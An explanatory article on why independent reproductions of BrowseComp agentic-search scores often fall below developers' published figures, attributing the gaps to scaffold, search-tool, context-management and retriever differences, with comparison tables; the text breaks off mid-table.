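# Why independent reproductions of agentic search scores often fall below developers' reported numbers

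## What BrowseComp measures and how a search agent is scored

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that tests whether an AI model can find obscure facts on the web. OpenAI released it in April 2025, and developers now cite it more than any other benchmark for agentic search, in which the model chooses its own queries, reads the results and decides what to look for next. When a company launches a model, it often publishes the share of questions the model answered correctly, which is the reported score. When someone outside the company runs the same questions on the same model (a reproduction), the score is often lower, sometimes by ten percentage points (about 127 questions) or more.

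A search agent's score depends on the model and on the configuration, which is everything else that affects the score. A language model produces text and cannot fetch web pages by itself, so it needs software that sends its queries to a search service and returns the results. The run also needs rules for how long the model may continue and a way to grade the final answer. Explaining a gap between two scores mostly means finding where their configurations differ, which is hard without knowing how a run gets from the question to the grade.

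### Questions written backwards

The people who wrote the questions began with the answers. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes the procedure: the writer picks an object, such as a person or a place, and then chooses a set of properties that together identify it and nothing else. OpenAI distributes the questions in encrypted form and asks people not to publish them, since a question that sits on the open web next to its answer no longer tests much. So here is an invented one, about a lighthouse that does not exist:

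> A lighthouse first lit in the 1880s stands on an island with fewer than 200 inhabitants. One of its keepers later published a book about seabirds. A film crew used the tower for a drama released between 1960 and 1975, and the island's only school closed in the same decade that the light went out permanently. What is the lighthouse called?

The answer is "Skarrow Light". Someone who has the name can check it in a few minutes by looking up the dates, the population, the book and the film. Finding the name is much harder because no single clue is distinctive. Many lighthouses date from the 1880s, and many small islands have lost their school. The searcher has to guess which clue is easiest to trace on the web (probably the seabird book), collect candidates and eliminate them one at a time.

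But a writer who works backwards knows only that Skarrow Light fits the clues, and cannot be certain that no other lighthouse does without examining them all. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*, OpenAI encouraged writers to choose topics they knew and to combine several conditions, which makes a second valid answer less likely. It also removed 21 of the 1,287 questions because their reference answers were ambiguous or incorrect, leaving 1,266.

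Each question had to pass some checks of difficulty as well. *LakeQA* (2026), which introduces a later benchmark, lists them. Up to five simple search-engine queries must not reveal the answer directly. Strong models of the time, including OpenAI's own Deep Research agent, had to fail. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added conditions. Using models as a filter has a side effect on the early scores: a model that helped to screen the questions will do badly on whatever survived the screening, so low first results partly reflect selection. (Deep Research nevertheless went on to answer about half of the finished set. That is less odd than it looks, since one failure does not mean that an agent will fail every time.)

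People find the questions hard too. Weights & Biases reports that in OpenAI's human test, people attempted 1,255 questions and solved 29.2% within two hours, and 86.4% of those solutions matched the reference answer. Scored the way models are, people therefore got about 25%. The mismatches could be human mistakes, faulty reference answers or second valid answers, and the percentages don't show which. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same type, required candidate question writers to try ten BrowseComp questions, spend at least two hours on one before giving up, and get at least two right, which is close to the human score in OpenAI's test.

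OpenAI ran Deep Research on the BrowseComp questions 64 times, and Weights & Biases reports that the agent solved some questions every time and others never. For most of the questions it never solved, the agent could find supporting evidence once it was given the answer. This is good evidence that those questions could be answered from the web and that the agent was failing to find the facts by searching. It also means that BrowseComp covers a fairly narrow skill. Because the benchmark asks only for short facts, a model could do well on it and still write a poor research report.

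### One question through an agent

When an evaluator gives a model the lighthouse question, the question goes first to the scaffold, also called a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and returns their results. The scaffold builds a prompt from the question, a description of the tools and instructions for formatting the answer. EvalScope's *BrowseComp*, the documentation for one open evaluation package, specifies that the response include an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level.

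The model writes some reasoning and then a request to search for, say, "lighthouse keeper author seabirds island". The scaffold forwards this request to the search tool, a service that turns a query into a list of results, typically titles and addresses with a line or two of text from each page. The results depend heavily on what the service has indexed. If the only page about the keeper's book is on a local history society's site that the service has never visited, the page will not come up, however well the model reasons. Search services also change over time and disclose little about how they work. *BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, identifies this as an obstacle to fair comparison between agents.

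One result looks promising, so the model opens it with the page reader, which returns the page's text or, in some scaffolds, a summary of it. A summary saves space but can omit the one sentence about the school that would have ruled out a wrong island. Some evaluators also give the scaffold a blocklist of web addresses that the agent is barred from opening because they may contain benchmark answers.

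The first candidate turns out to be on an island of 4,000 people, so the model discards it, searches for film locations instead and opens another page. In the simplest scaffold, called ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting"), the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Every query, result list and page stays in its context for the rest of the run. *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, credits this method to a 2023 paper by Yao and colleagues. It also notes that a single attempt at a question often takes hundreds of searches when developers train such agents.

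An agent that keeps every search result and page in its history can run out of room during hundreds of searches, because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. This limit is called its context window. For illustration, if a result list takes 2,000 tokens and a page takes 8,000, a round with one search and one page adds 10,000 tokens. A 200,000-token window is then full after twenty rounds, before counting the model's own reasoning. At that point the run ends unless the scaffold has context management, meaning rules for shortening or clearing the history so that the search can continue. The evaluator may also set a turn cap, a maximum number of rounds of tool use per question. If the agent needed 45 rounds to reach Skarrow Light and the cap is 30, it either guesses or returns nothing, and a blank answer scores no higher than a wrong one.

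Say that the agent gets there. It explains how the clues fit, gives "the Skarrow lighthouse" as its exact answer and puts its confidence at 90%. The reference answer reads "Skarrow Light". A program that compared the two strings letter by letter would reject it, so evaluators use a judge, a second language model call that decides whether the answer matches the reference. In Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp*, the UK AI Security Institute's implementation of the test, the judge returns either "correct" or "incorrect", with no partial credit. The score is the number of correct verdicts divided by the number of questions. (Judges make mistakes, so even this last step can move the score.)

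Someone running Inspect Evals can make several choices about the test without noticing. Browsing is off by default, so the basic command tests what the model can answer without web access. With browsing on, an OpenAI model that supports it uses OpenAI's built-in search, while other models use Tavily or Google, so two models given the same test may use different search services. The model under test also grades its own answers unless the user names a judge.

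### Scores, and what they are scores of

Inspect Evals lists OpenAI's early scores for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, as 0.6% without browsing and 1.9% with it, so web access alone helped very little. The reasoning model o1 scored 9.9% without browsing, which suggests that models can answer some questions from memory and inference, and that BrowseComp is not purely a test of search. Weights & Biases reports that Deep Research, which OpenAI had trained for persistent browsing, scored 51.5%.

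By September 2026 the best models had passed 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes a launch table in which that model scores 91.5%, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The table omits a higher score that R&D World (2026), a trade publication, had already printed from an Anthropic system card, the technical document that accompanies a model's release. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% when several agents shared the work.

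| Model | Configuration, as far as stated | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no browsing | 0.6% | Inspect Evals |
| GPT-4o | browsing | 1.9% | Inspect Evals |
| o1 | no browsing | 9.9% | Inspect Evals |
| Deep Research | browsing | 51.5% | Weights & Biases |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | single agent | 84.3% | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | multi-agent | 88.5% | R&D World |
| Claude Mythos 5 | single agent | 88.0% | R&D World |
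| Claude Mythos 5 | multi-agent | 93.3% | R&D World |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | best result at any effort | 90.4% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | best result at any effort | 90.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | best result at any effort | 91.5% | OpenAI |

The paired rows for the two Claude models are the clearest evidence that a score depends on the configuration as well as the model. Moving from one agent to several added 4.2 points for Opus 4.8 and 5.3 for Mythos 5, which rose from 88.0% to 93.3%. Claude Fable 5 has the same underlying weights as Mythos 5, and R&D World's table treats their scores as effectively equal, except where a safety filter switches a Fable 5 run to Opus 4.8. OpenAI lists Fable 5 at 87.4%. The same weights therefore have three published scores, and their rank relative to GPT-6 Astra depends on which one is used.

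Another way to raise a score is to let the agent try each question many times and then choose among its answers. Weights & Biases reports that this improved Deep Research's performance by up to 25 percent. The best method was to keep the answer with the highest model confidence. An evaluator who allows only one attempt per question should expect a lower score.

On other benchmarks the configuration can matter far more. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules it has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a harness that preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and compacts long conversations, the score was 99.9%, at a lower total cost ($19,000 against $26,000). The 37-point gap shows that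 a harness can keep a model's score well below what the model is capable of, though it doesn't indicate the size of the effect on BrowseComp, which is a different task.

Reproductions have come close to the reported scores when there is little to configure. Inspect Evals measured GPT-4o without browsing at 0.9%, against OpenAI's 0.6%. With OpenAI's built-in browsing tool, it measured 2.5% on the first 276 questions, against 1.9%. For o1, it measured 10% against 9.9%, using only the first 100 questions, partly because a full run would have cost an estimated $350 to $400. These scores are easier to match because all of them are low and two of the three comparisons involve no search. The results differed more on calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence departs from how often it is right. For o1, OpenAI reported 65% and Inspect Evals found 48%. OpenAI's paper did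 not give its formula, so Inspect Evals used a common one. That may well account for much of the difference, although the smaller sample could also have contributed.

Developers vary in how much of a configuration they publish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no BrowseComp result in its agentic search section, but its entry for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is fairly complete. It lists the tools (web search, page fetching, code execution and a way to call tools from code), the limit of one million tokens per run, the absence of context compaction and the judge, Claude Opus 4.6. The full blocklist is in an appendix. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra has only a general note. According to the note, each score is the best result across settings for how long the model reasons, and OpenAI ran its own models in its research environment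 or through its API, where output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's because the system prompts and tools differ. The BrowseComp row has no footnote, so anyone trying to reproduce the 91.5% cannot tell from the table which effort setting produced it, which search tool the model used or when a run had to stop.

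## Matching a reproduction to the right reported score

Developers often publish two or three BrowseComp scores for one model, each from a different configuration. When an evaluator's own run scores lower, the size of the gap depends on which published score they compare it with. For example, Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, has published three scores for its model GLM-5, and one outside run falls 11, 17 and 31 points below them.

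### Four models in a plain loop

That run comes from *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The purpose of the study was to find out how agents fail as the context fills up, not to check anyone's scores. As a baseline, the researchers ran four models in a plain ReAct loop that keeps the whole history: Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax's MiniMax-M2.5. All four are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The researchers left out closed models such as GPT-5.4 because they needed to read the models' reasoning, which providers of closed models usually encrypt.

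Xia and colleagues used 100 of the 1,266 questions, ran each model on them five times and allowed at most 100 turns per question. They took their scaffold from Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent. Serper, a commercial search service, supplied ten results per query and fetched the pages. A small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then extracted the relevant parts of each page, so the agent worked from summaries. Each agent could use its model's entire context window, which is about 200,000 tokens for three of the models and 256,000 for Qwen3.5.

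GLM-4.7 scored 33.8%, Qwen3.5 35.0%, MiniMax-M2.5 36.0% and GLM-5 44.6%. (The MiniMax figure is the sum of the 34.2% of runs that ended in a correct answer the model was confident of and the 1.8% that ended in a correct answer it was unsure of. The same sum gives the published totals for the other three models.) The developers report between 52% and 79% for these models in their main results tables.

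In the plain loop, the agents stopped on their own, so the 100-turn cap wasn't to blame. No BrowseComp run by any of the four models ended without an answer because it hit the cap or filled the context window. GLM-4.7 averaged only 28 tool calls per question, and Qwen3.5 only 22. In 45% to 58% of runs, depending on the model, the agent either gave up or gave a wrong answer while noting in its reasoning that a clue was unconfirmed. GLM-4.7 tended to give up, whereas MiniMax-M2.5 nearly always guessed.

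Developers get their highest scores from scaffolds that periodically clear the history, which Xia and colleagues also found keeps agents searching for longer. A plain-loop score and a context-managed score therefore measure rather different things, even for the same model on the same questions.

The small sample could also lower the scores. A random 100 of the 1,266 questions could easily be five points harder than the full set, or ten with bad luck, and all four models would then score low together. Repeating the test on the same questions can't reveal this, because it only shows how much a score varies between runs (over five runs, the standard deviation was 2.0 points for GLM-4.7 and 3.6 for Qwen3.5). Still, a sample effect can't plausibly explain a gap of thirty or forty points.

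### Three scores for GLM-5

*GLM-5* (2026), the GLM-5 Team's technical report from Zhipu, lists two BrowseComp scores for GLM-5, 62.0% in the ordinary row of its results table and 75.9% in the row marked as using context management. Xia and colleagues' baseline had no context management, so 62.0% looks like the right comparison, and the gap would be 17.4 points.

But the 62.0 is a context-managed score too. In the section on search agents, the GLM-5 Team report that the model scored 55.3% at first and 62.0% with keep-recent, which kept the tool results from the latest five rounds and replaced older ones with a short notice. An appendix gives the same rule for runs without context management, where the team "retain details from the most recent 5 turns". In this table, then, "without context management" seems to mean something like "without ever restarting". The score for a plain loop is 55.3,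 which appears in the text but not in the table. Measured against that score, the gap is 10.7 points.

An outside test supports this reading. In *ClueFlow*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran GLM-5's successor, GLM-5.1, in a plain loop and then with keep-recent. Its score rose 6.6 points, from 60.0% to 66.6%, close to the 6.7-point gap between Zhipu's two figures for GLM-5. The models differ, so this isn't proof, but keep-recent should produce a gain of about this size.

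Using the correct figure could also change a ranking. The GLM-5 Team claim the top BrowseComp score among leading models both with and without context management. In the ordinary row, GLM-5 scores 62.0, narrowly ahead of the rival open-weight model Kimi K2.5 at 60.6. With a score of 55.3, GLM-5 would come second, unless Kimi's score also involved some pruning.

The 75.9 has a different problem, because *GLM-5* gives two accounts of how the team got it. The section on search agents says they combined keep-recent with discard-all. The scaffold trimmed old results continuously and restarted from a fresh context whenever the total passed 32,000 tokens. The evaluation section and the appendix mention only discard-all, "the same" strategy that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 used. An evaluator who follows the wrong account could get a much lower score. When Wang and colleagues tried both on GLM-5.1,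 discard-all alone scored 63.2% and the combination 72.9%.

The combination is the likelier source of the 75.9. In the section on search agents, which is the more specific of the two, the team report that the combination beat discard-all alone at every budget they tried. But the description is incomplete. In *"Hierarchical Context Management" Reproducibility?*, a Hugging Face user, pandemo, asked Zhipu exactly what the scaffold deletes and whether the restart can happen more than once. The scaffold might delete everything after the question, only the tool results, or the tool calls and results but not the model's reasoning. These details matter because other groups implement the rule differently. In Xia and colleagues' version, "discard-all" removes every tool result except the last.

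### The other models

GLM-4.7 has two scores in the same table, 52.0% and 67.5%. The plain loop's 33.8% is 18.2 points below the lower one. However, the appendix doesn't limit the five-turn rule to GLM-5, so the 52.0% may well be another keep-recent score. Xia and colleagues got 42.0% from GLM-4.7 with their own keep-recent rule, which is 10.0 points below the reported 52.0% and close to the 10.7-point gap for GLM-5. Both gaps depend on the same 100 questions, so a slightly hard sample could account for a good part of each.

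Qwen3.5-397B has no reported plain-loop score. Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3.5*, gives 69.0% with a rule that removes older tool results once they reach a set length, and 78.6% with discard-all. Xia and colleagues' 35.0% is 34.0 points below the first and 43.6 below the second. With roughly corresponding rules, they got 43.8% and 44.6%, still 25 and 34 points short. Matching the context handling more closely therefore closes a smaller share of the gap than it did for GLM-4.7. Another part of the configuration, or several parts together, must have a large effect on the score.

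MiniMax reported a single BrowseComp score for M2.5, 76.3%, in its launch post. Its scaffold discards all history once the agent has used 30% of the maximum context, which would be about 60,000 tokens with a 200,000-token window. Xia and colleagues' score of 36.0% is 40.3 points lower. This is one of the largest gaps on record for an open-weight model, but also one of the least informative, because only MiniMax's agent restarts.

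Wang and colleagues ran the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the full benchmark in a plain loop with up to 800 browsing calls per question, and it scored 37.5%. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the model, reports 61.0% with older tool results pruned. Wang and colleagues then trained the model with their own method, gave it a structured record of its findings to work from, and reached 60.0%. That is 22.5 points above the score they measured for the original model, but one point below the score Qwen reports for it. Someone who read only the *ClueFlow* results would think the original model much weaker than someone who read only Qwen's.

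The table below compares the reported and reproduced scores. Xia et al. and Wang et al. used a plain loop in every row. The gap is the reported score minus the reproduced score, in percentage points.

| Model | Reported | Configuration behind the reported score | Reproduced | By | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 55.3% | plain loop | 44.6% | Xia and colleagues | 10.7 |
| GLM-5 | 62.0% | keep-recent | 44.6% | Xia and colleagues | 17.4 |
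| GLM-5 | 75.9% | discard-all, probably with keep-recent | 44.6% | Xia and colleagues | 31.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 52.0% | probably keep-recent | 33.8% | Xia and colleagues | 18.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 67.5% | context management | 33.8% | Xia and colleagues | 33.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.0% | older tool results pruned | 35.0% | Xia and colleagues | 34.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78.6% | discard-all | 35.0% | Xia and colleagues | 43.6 |
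| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.3% | discard-all at 30% of context | 36.0% | Xia and colleagues | 40.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 61.0% | older tool results pruned | 37.5% | Wang and colleagues | 23.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.6% | no browsing | 0.9% | Inspect Evals | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.9% | browsing | 2.5% | Inspect Evals | −0.6 |
| o1 | 9.9% | no browsing | 10% | Inspect Evals | −0.1 |

Among the open-weight models, only the first row compares two plain loops. It also has the smallest gap.

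### Reading the notes

Developers put most of the configuration in the notes under a results table or in an appendix. Copying these notes into a grid next to one's own settings makes the blanks easy to see. This grid covers the three developers above and Xia and colleagues' plain-loop run.

| | GLM-5 | Qwen3.5-397B | MiniMax-M2.5 | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's tools | search, open, find, Python | not stated | those of WebExplorer, an earlier agent | search, visit |
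| Search service | not stated | not stated | not stated | Serper |
| Context rule | three variants | two variants | one variant | none |
| Turn cap | not stated | not stated | not stated | 100 |
| Runs | not stated | not stated | not stated | five |

MiniMax reports in its notes that it averaged its coding results over four runs and a financial modelling test over three, but it gives no number of runs for BrowseComp. The appendix to *GLM-5* likewise specifies five runs for one test of command-line work and a single run for a cybersecurity test, but no number for BrowseComp. A single run is a natural guess in both cases, given what a full pass costs, but neither source confirms it. The number of runs matters most to an evaluator trying to explain a gap of two or three points, which ordinary variation between runs could produce.

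The missing turn caps are more serious because Zhipu's team show that BrowseComp accuracy rises with the compute budget, so the 75.9 is the score at some particular budget. They give a context limit of 202,752 tokens for Humanity's Last Exam with tools, but no comparable total for BrowseComp. Outside groups therefore have to choose their own limits, which range from 100 turns for Xia and colleagues to 800 browsing calls for Wang and colleagues.

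Two other settings, the number of agents and the reasoning effort, usually appear in the name of a row or column, if anywhere. None of the three developers mentions more than one agent, and it is fair to assume a single agent for these models. It wouldn't be for Anthropic's, since Claude Mythos 5 has separate single-agent and multi-agent scores. Reasoning effort controls how long a model thinks before it acts. A table may give the best result at any effort, as OpenAI's does for GPT-6 Astra, and an evaluator who runs the model at its default effort is then comparing that score with the highest one across all effort settings.

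GLM-5's configuration includes a Python tool, which is easy to overlook. Xia and colleagues' agents could search and visit pages but could not run code. This probably makes little difference on most BrowseComp questions, which ask for obscure facts rather than calculations, though an agent could use code to work through a long list of candidates.

Method names are the most misleading basis for matching scores, because different groups use the same name for different things. Alibaba Cloud calls its pruning of old tool results "context-folding". In the research literature, the term also refers to having the main agent hand subtasks to sub-agents and get back only a summary from each. Xia and colleagues tested that arrangement with Qwen3.5-397B and got 54.0%. An evaluator who matched the two by name would report a meaningless gap of 15 points from the 69.0. The safest course is to record what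 the scaffold deletes, when it deletes it and what remains, and to match on that.

### Scores for other companies' models

A reported score is one that a developer publishes for its own model. The results table for a new model usually includes competitors, but their scores in that table don't count as reported scores. If Zhipu runs Claude, the result is a reproduction and can come out low for all the usual reasons. Zhipu also has little incentive to spend weeks finding the search tools and context rule that best suit a competitor's model.

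Two tables from early 2026 give Claude Opus 4.5 scores that differ by as much as 30.8 points on the same benchmark. *GLM-5* reports 37.0%, or 57.8% with context management, while Alibaba Cloud lists 67.8% without saying who ran the test or how. The choice of figure affects how each developer's own model compares. With context management, GLM-5 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 18 points using the 57.8% figure, but by 8 using Alibaba Cloud's. Anthropic's own documentation is a better starting point for reproducing a Claude score than either table.

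Matching scores in two tables may come from the same measurement. MiniMax's model card for M2.1, an earlier model, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.0%, Gemini 3 Pro at 37.8% and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 51.4%. Zhipu's later table lists the same three scores. Separate runs on the live web would be unlikely to agree to a tenth of a point on all three models, so the two companies probably took at least some of the scores from a common source.

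Labels can change when scores move from table to table. All three companies list GPT-5.2 at 65.8%. Zhipu lists the score with context management and labels the model "xhigh", the model's highest effort setting. MiniMax lists it without context management and labels the model "thinking". Alibaba Cloud specifies neither the effort setting nor the use of context management. At most one of Zhipu's and MiniMax's placements can be right, and an evaluator who relied on MiniMax's would compare a run without context management to a score that may have used it.

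Research papers also copy published scores into their tables. Wang and colleagues list Tongyi DeepResearch at 43.4% and MiroThinker-1.7-mini, another open research agent, at 67.9%, both taken from published reports. They point out that the systems differ in tools and budgets, and they put the models they ran themselves under a separate heading. Without that separation, readers could mistake a copied score for independent confirmation.

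### How close a reproduction can get

Some reproductions match the reported scores, as Inspect Evals' reproduction of OpenAI's early figures did. The closeness is partly luck, because so few answers were correct. GPT-4o's 2.5% with browsing amounts to seven questions out of 276, and o1's 10% to ten out of 100. Three more correct answers from o1 would have opened a three-point gap. The comparison for GPT-4o without browsing is more reliable because it was the only one to use the full set of 1,266 questions, which Inspect Evals could afford because the run cost only about $20. The two scores differ by three or four questions.

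Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, has made a broader comparison using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A model can answer them without a search tool, a page reader or any rule for trimming its history, so there is much less to get wrong in reproducing a score. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers, released between 2023 and 2025, and compared its published score with the score from Epoch's own evaluation.

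| Model | Reported GPQA Diamond score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. It looked specifically for signs that developers had raised their scores by sampling many answers and taking the majority, and found none. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so its row uses a third party's figure that the company endorsed. Six of the seven scores published by developers are higher than Epoch's, and across all seven the developers' scores average 1.1 points higher.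 Developers' scores may therefore run slightly high, but the difference is too small for a test of this size to confirm.

The comparison with GPQA is good evidence against the simplest explanation of BrowseComp gaps, that developers make their numbers up. Companies whose GPQA scores can be reproduced to within three points are unlikely to be inventing thirty points on BrowseComp. The comparison doesn't rule out that a developer tries many search configurations and publishes the best score, because GPQA leaves much less room for this than BrowseComp does.

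None of the outside runs of open-weight models described above can show how much of a BrowseComp gap is due to the configuration, because none used the developer's settings on all the questions.

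## Choosing the scaffold and search tools

An evaluator trying to reproduce the BrowseComp scores of GLM-5, Qwen3.5 or MiniMax-M2.5 has to choose a search service without knowing which one the developer used. The search service, the page reader and any missing extra tools can each cause the agent to miss answers. The evaluator can't tell from the final score whether a model never saw the right page or saw it and reasoned badly.

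### Where answers get lost

An agent can miss a page even if the search service has indexed it. If the page that would lead to Skarrow Light ranks fourteenth and the tool returns ten results, the agent doesn't see it.

Some evaluators add backup search services. *HybridResearcher* (2026) tests a research agent on BrowseComp with a tool that searches Brave first. If Brave returns nothing and the query contains several quoted phrases, the tool rewrites the query so that any one phrase can match, and tries Brave again. If Brave still returns nothing, the tool sends the query to Serper, which returns Google's results. The agent in *InfoAgent* (2025) starts with Google and falls back on Brave and Bing. In both systems, the backup runs only when the first service returns no results. Irrelevant results don't trigger it, though they are probably the more common failure with obscure questions.

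The number of search results may matter less than the text under each one, which the agent uses to decide which pages to open. *InfoAgent* returns five results per query because its developers found that more used up tokens without improving performance, while the setup in *LiveBrowseComp* returns up to ten. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes a forecasting agent that searches with Brave, reports that requesting extra snippets generally helped.

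Next, the page reader has to fetch the page. Some sites block automated readers, some pages load their text through scripts, and some PDFs are scans that contain no text. *Deep Research Agents* (2025), a survey, distinguishes agents that query a search engine through an API from agents that operate a browser much as a person would. The browser is slower but can extract content that appears only once a page has loaded. A page reader can also lose pages to ordinary limits, such as a 15-second timeout or a two-megabyte cap. In *HybridResearcher*'s setup, the key for Jina Reader, a popular page-fetching service, is optional, so two people running the same code could be reading pages with different tools.

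While building BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents, Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 for the web pages that support each answer and then tried to download them. For 137 of 1,142 questions (12%), at least one page failed to download. This isn't an estimate of lost answers, because o3 invented some of the addresses and an agent doesn't always need every supporting page. But as a rough indication of how often fetching fails, it suggests that the problem is more than minor.

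Many page-reading tools give the agent only a summary or excerpt of a page. In the *LiveBrowseComp* setup, the agent supplies an address and a goal, and the tool returns a summary focused on that goal. The summary may well omit clues unrelated to the goal, and the agent can't tell that the page mentioned them. *InfoAgent*'s tool splits the page into chunks of 2,048 tokens and keeps only the one ranked most relevant. Documents in BrowseComp-Plus average about 32,000 characters, or very roughly 8,000 tokens, so such a tool would discard about three-quarters of a page of that length.

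Extra tools matter for certain kinds of questions. Chen and colleagues found 42 BrowseComp questions (3.3% of the benchmark) that require distances from Google Maps. An agent without a map tool could get most of them wrong, although with Python it could calculate straight-line distances from coordinates. A scholarly search tool should also help with questions about academic papers, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

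### The tools behind two reported scores

Zhipu and StepFun, another Chinese developer, list the tools their agents used on BrowseComp. StepFun's list is in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report for a model that scores 69.0% on the benchmark with context management. The table compares both lists with two outside setups, one from *LiveBrowseComp* and one from *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional research tasks.

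| | GLM-5 | Step 3.5 Flash | *LiveBrowseComp* | *LifeSearch* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search service | not stated | not stated | Serper | Serper |
| Page reading | open a page, find text within it | a language model answers questions about the page | summary written towards a goal | Jina Reader |
| Code | Python | Python | Python for some models | yes |
| Other tools | none | Google Scholar, file download | Google Scholar and Google Maps for some models | none |

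The outside setups look fairly similar to the developers' own, and differ mainly in how the agent reads pages. With GLM-5's "open" and "find" tools, the agent appears to read the page's own text and search within it, since *GLM-5* doesn't mention a summarising model. An evaluator who gives GLM-5 a reader that summarises pages, as Xia and colleagues did, tests it with a tool its developer may never have used. For Step 3.5 Flash, a summarising reader would be the right choice.

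Search tools with the same name can also differ in how many queries they run per call. StepFun's search tool runs several in parallel. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of vague questions, notes that of two open agents, Tongyi DeepResearch can send several queries in one search call, while DR Tulu-8B sends one. Under a cap of 100 turns, an agent can make about 300 searches if it sends three queries per call, but only 100 if it sends one. Copying a developer's turn cap therefore gives the same search budget only if the search tool accepts the same number of queries per call.

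StepFun discloses more than Zhipu does. It gives the sampling settings, the number of runs (three) and a limit of 400 steps for the run without context management, and it points to a public repository for the system prompt. But StepFun still doesn't name its search service, and the experiment below suggests that search quality affects scores more than anything StepFun does specify about its tools.

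### BrowseComp-Plus: changing only the retriever

An evaluator using the live web can't change how a search service ranks its results, or keep the web from changing while comparing two services. Chen and colleagues avoided these problems with BrowseComp-Plus, which replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents. They released it in August 2025 and presented a revised version at the ACL conference in July 2026.

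BrowseComp-Plus started with all 1,266 BrowseComp questions. It gave o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find a supporting page for each clue. o3 failed on 124 questions, and download failures removed another 137. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005. They had to mark the passage that proved each clue, and if the evidence was incomplete, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up on the question. Of the questions they checked, 830 passed.

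A collection containing only the right pages would be too easy to search, so the researchers added distractors. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and the researchers searched Google for these and downloaded the results. The collection has 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 documents that support some part of the answer, and 2.9 of these contain the answer itself.

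The agent searches this collection through a retriever, the program that ranks documents for a query. Chen and colleagues tested several, and the main comparison is between two:

- BM25, a formula from the 1990s, matches words. A document scores higher if it contains the query's words, especially rare ones. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a correction for length stops long documents from winning merely by containing more words. BM25 can't connect "ornithology" in a query with a page that only mentions "seabirds".
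- Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Its training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The retriever computes a vector for every document in advance, computes one for the query and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to it.

In both cases the agent received the top five documents, cut to their first 512 tokens. The prompt, the questions and the judge stayed the same.

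| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question (BM25, then Qwen3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2, 21.7 |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9, 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% | 19.5, 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7% | 14.3% | 36.8% | 10.0, 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2, 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4, 8.7 |
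| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4, 6.0 |

GPT-5 gained 14.2 points from the better retriever while making fewer searches, so the gain can't come from more searching. The other models in the table gained between 10 and 22 points. Search quality alone could, in principle, explain a gap of ten points or more between a reported score and a reproduction.

The retriever also changed the ranking of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 by 3.5 points with BM25 but lost by 7.5 points with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. A weak search tool can therefore put some models at a greater disadvantage than others.

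Chen and colleagues also varied what happens after the first ranking. They gave GPT-4.1 a tool for opening whole documents, and in a separate test had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, reorder the top 20 results before GPT-4.1 saw them. Finally, they skipped the search and put all the supporting documents in the prompt. Since the model never changes, the scores show how much of a result can depend on the tools:

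| What GPT-4.1 had to work with | Score |
|---|---|
| No search | 3.9% |
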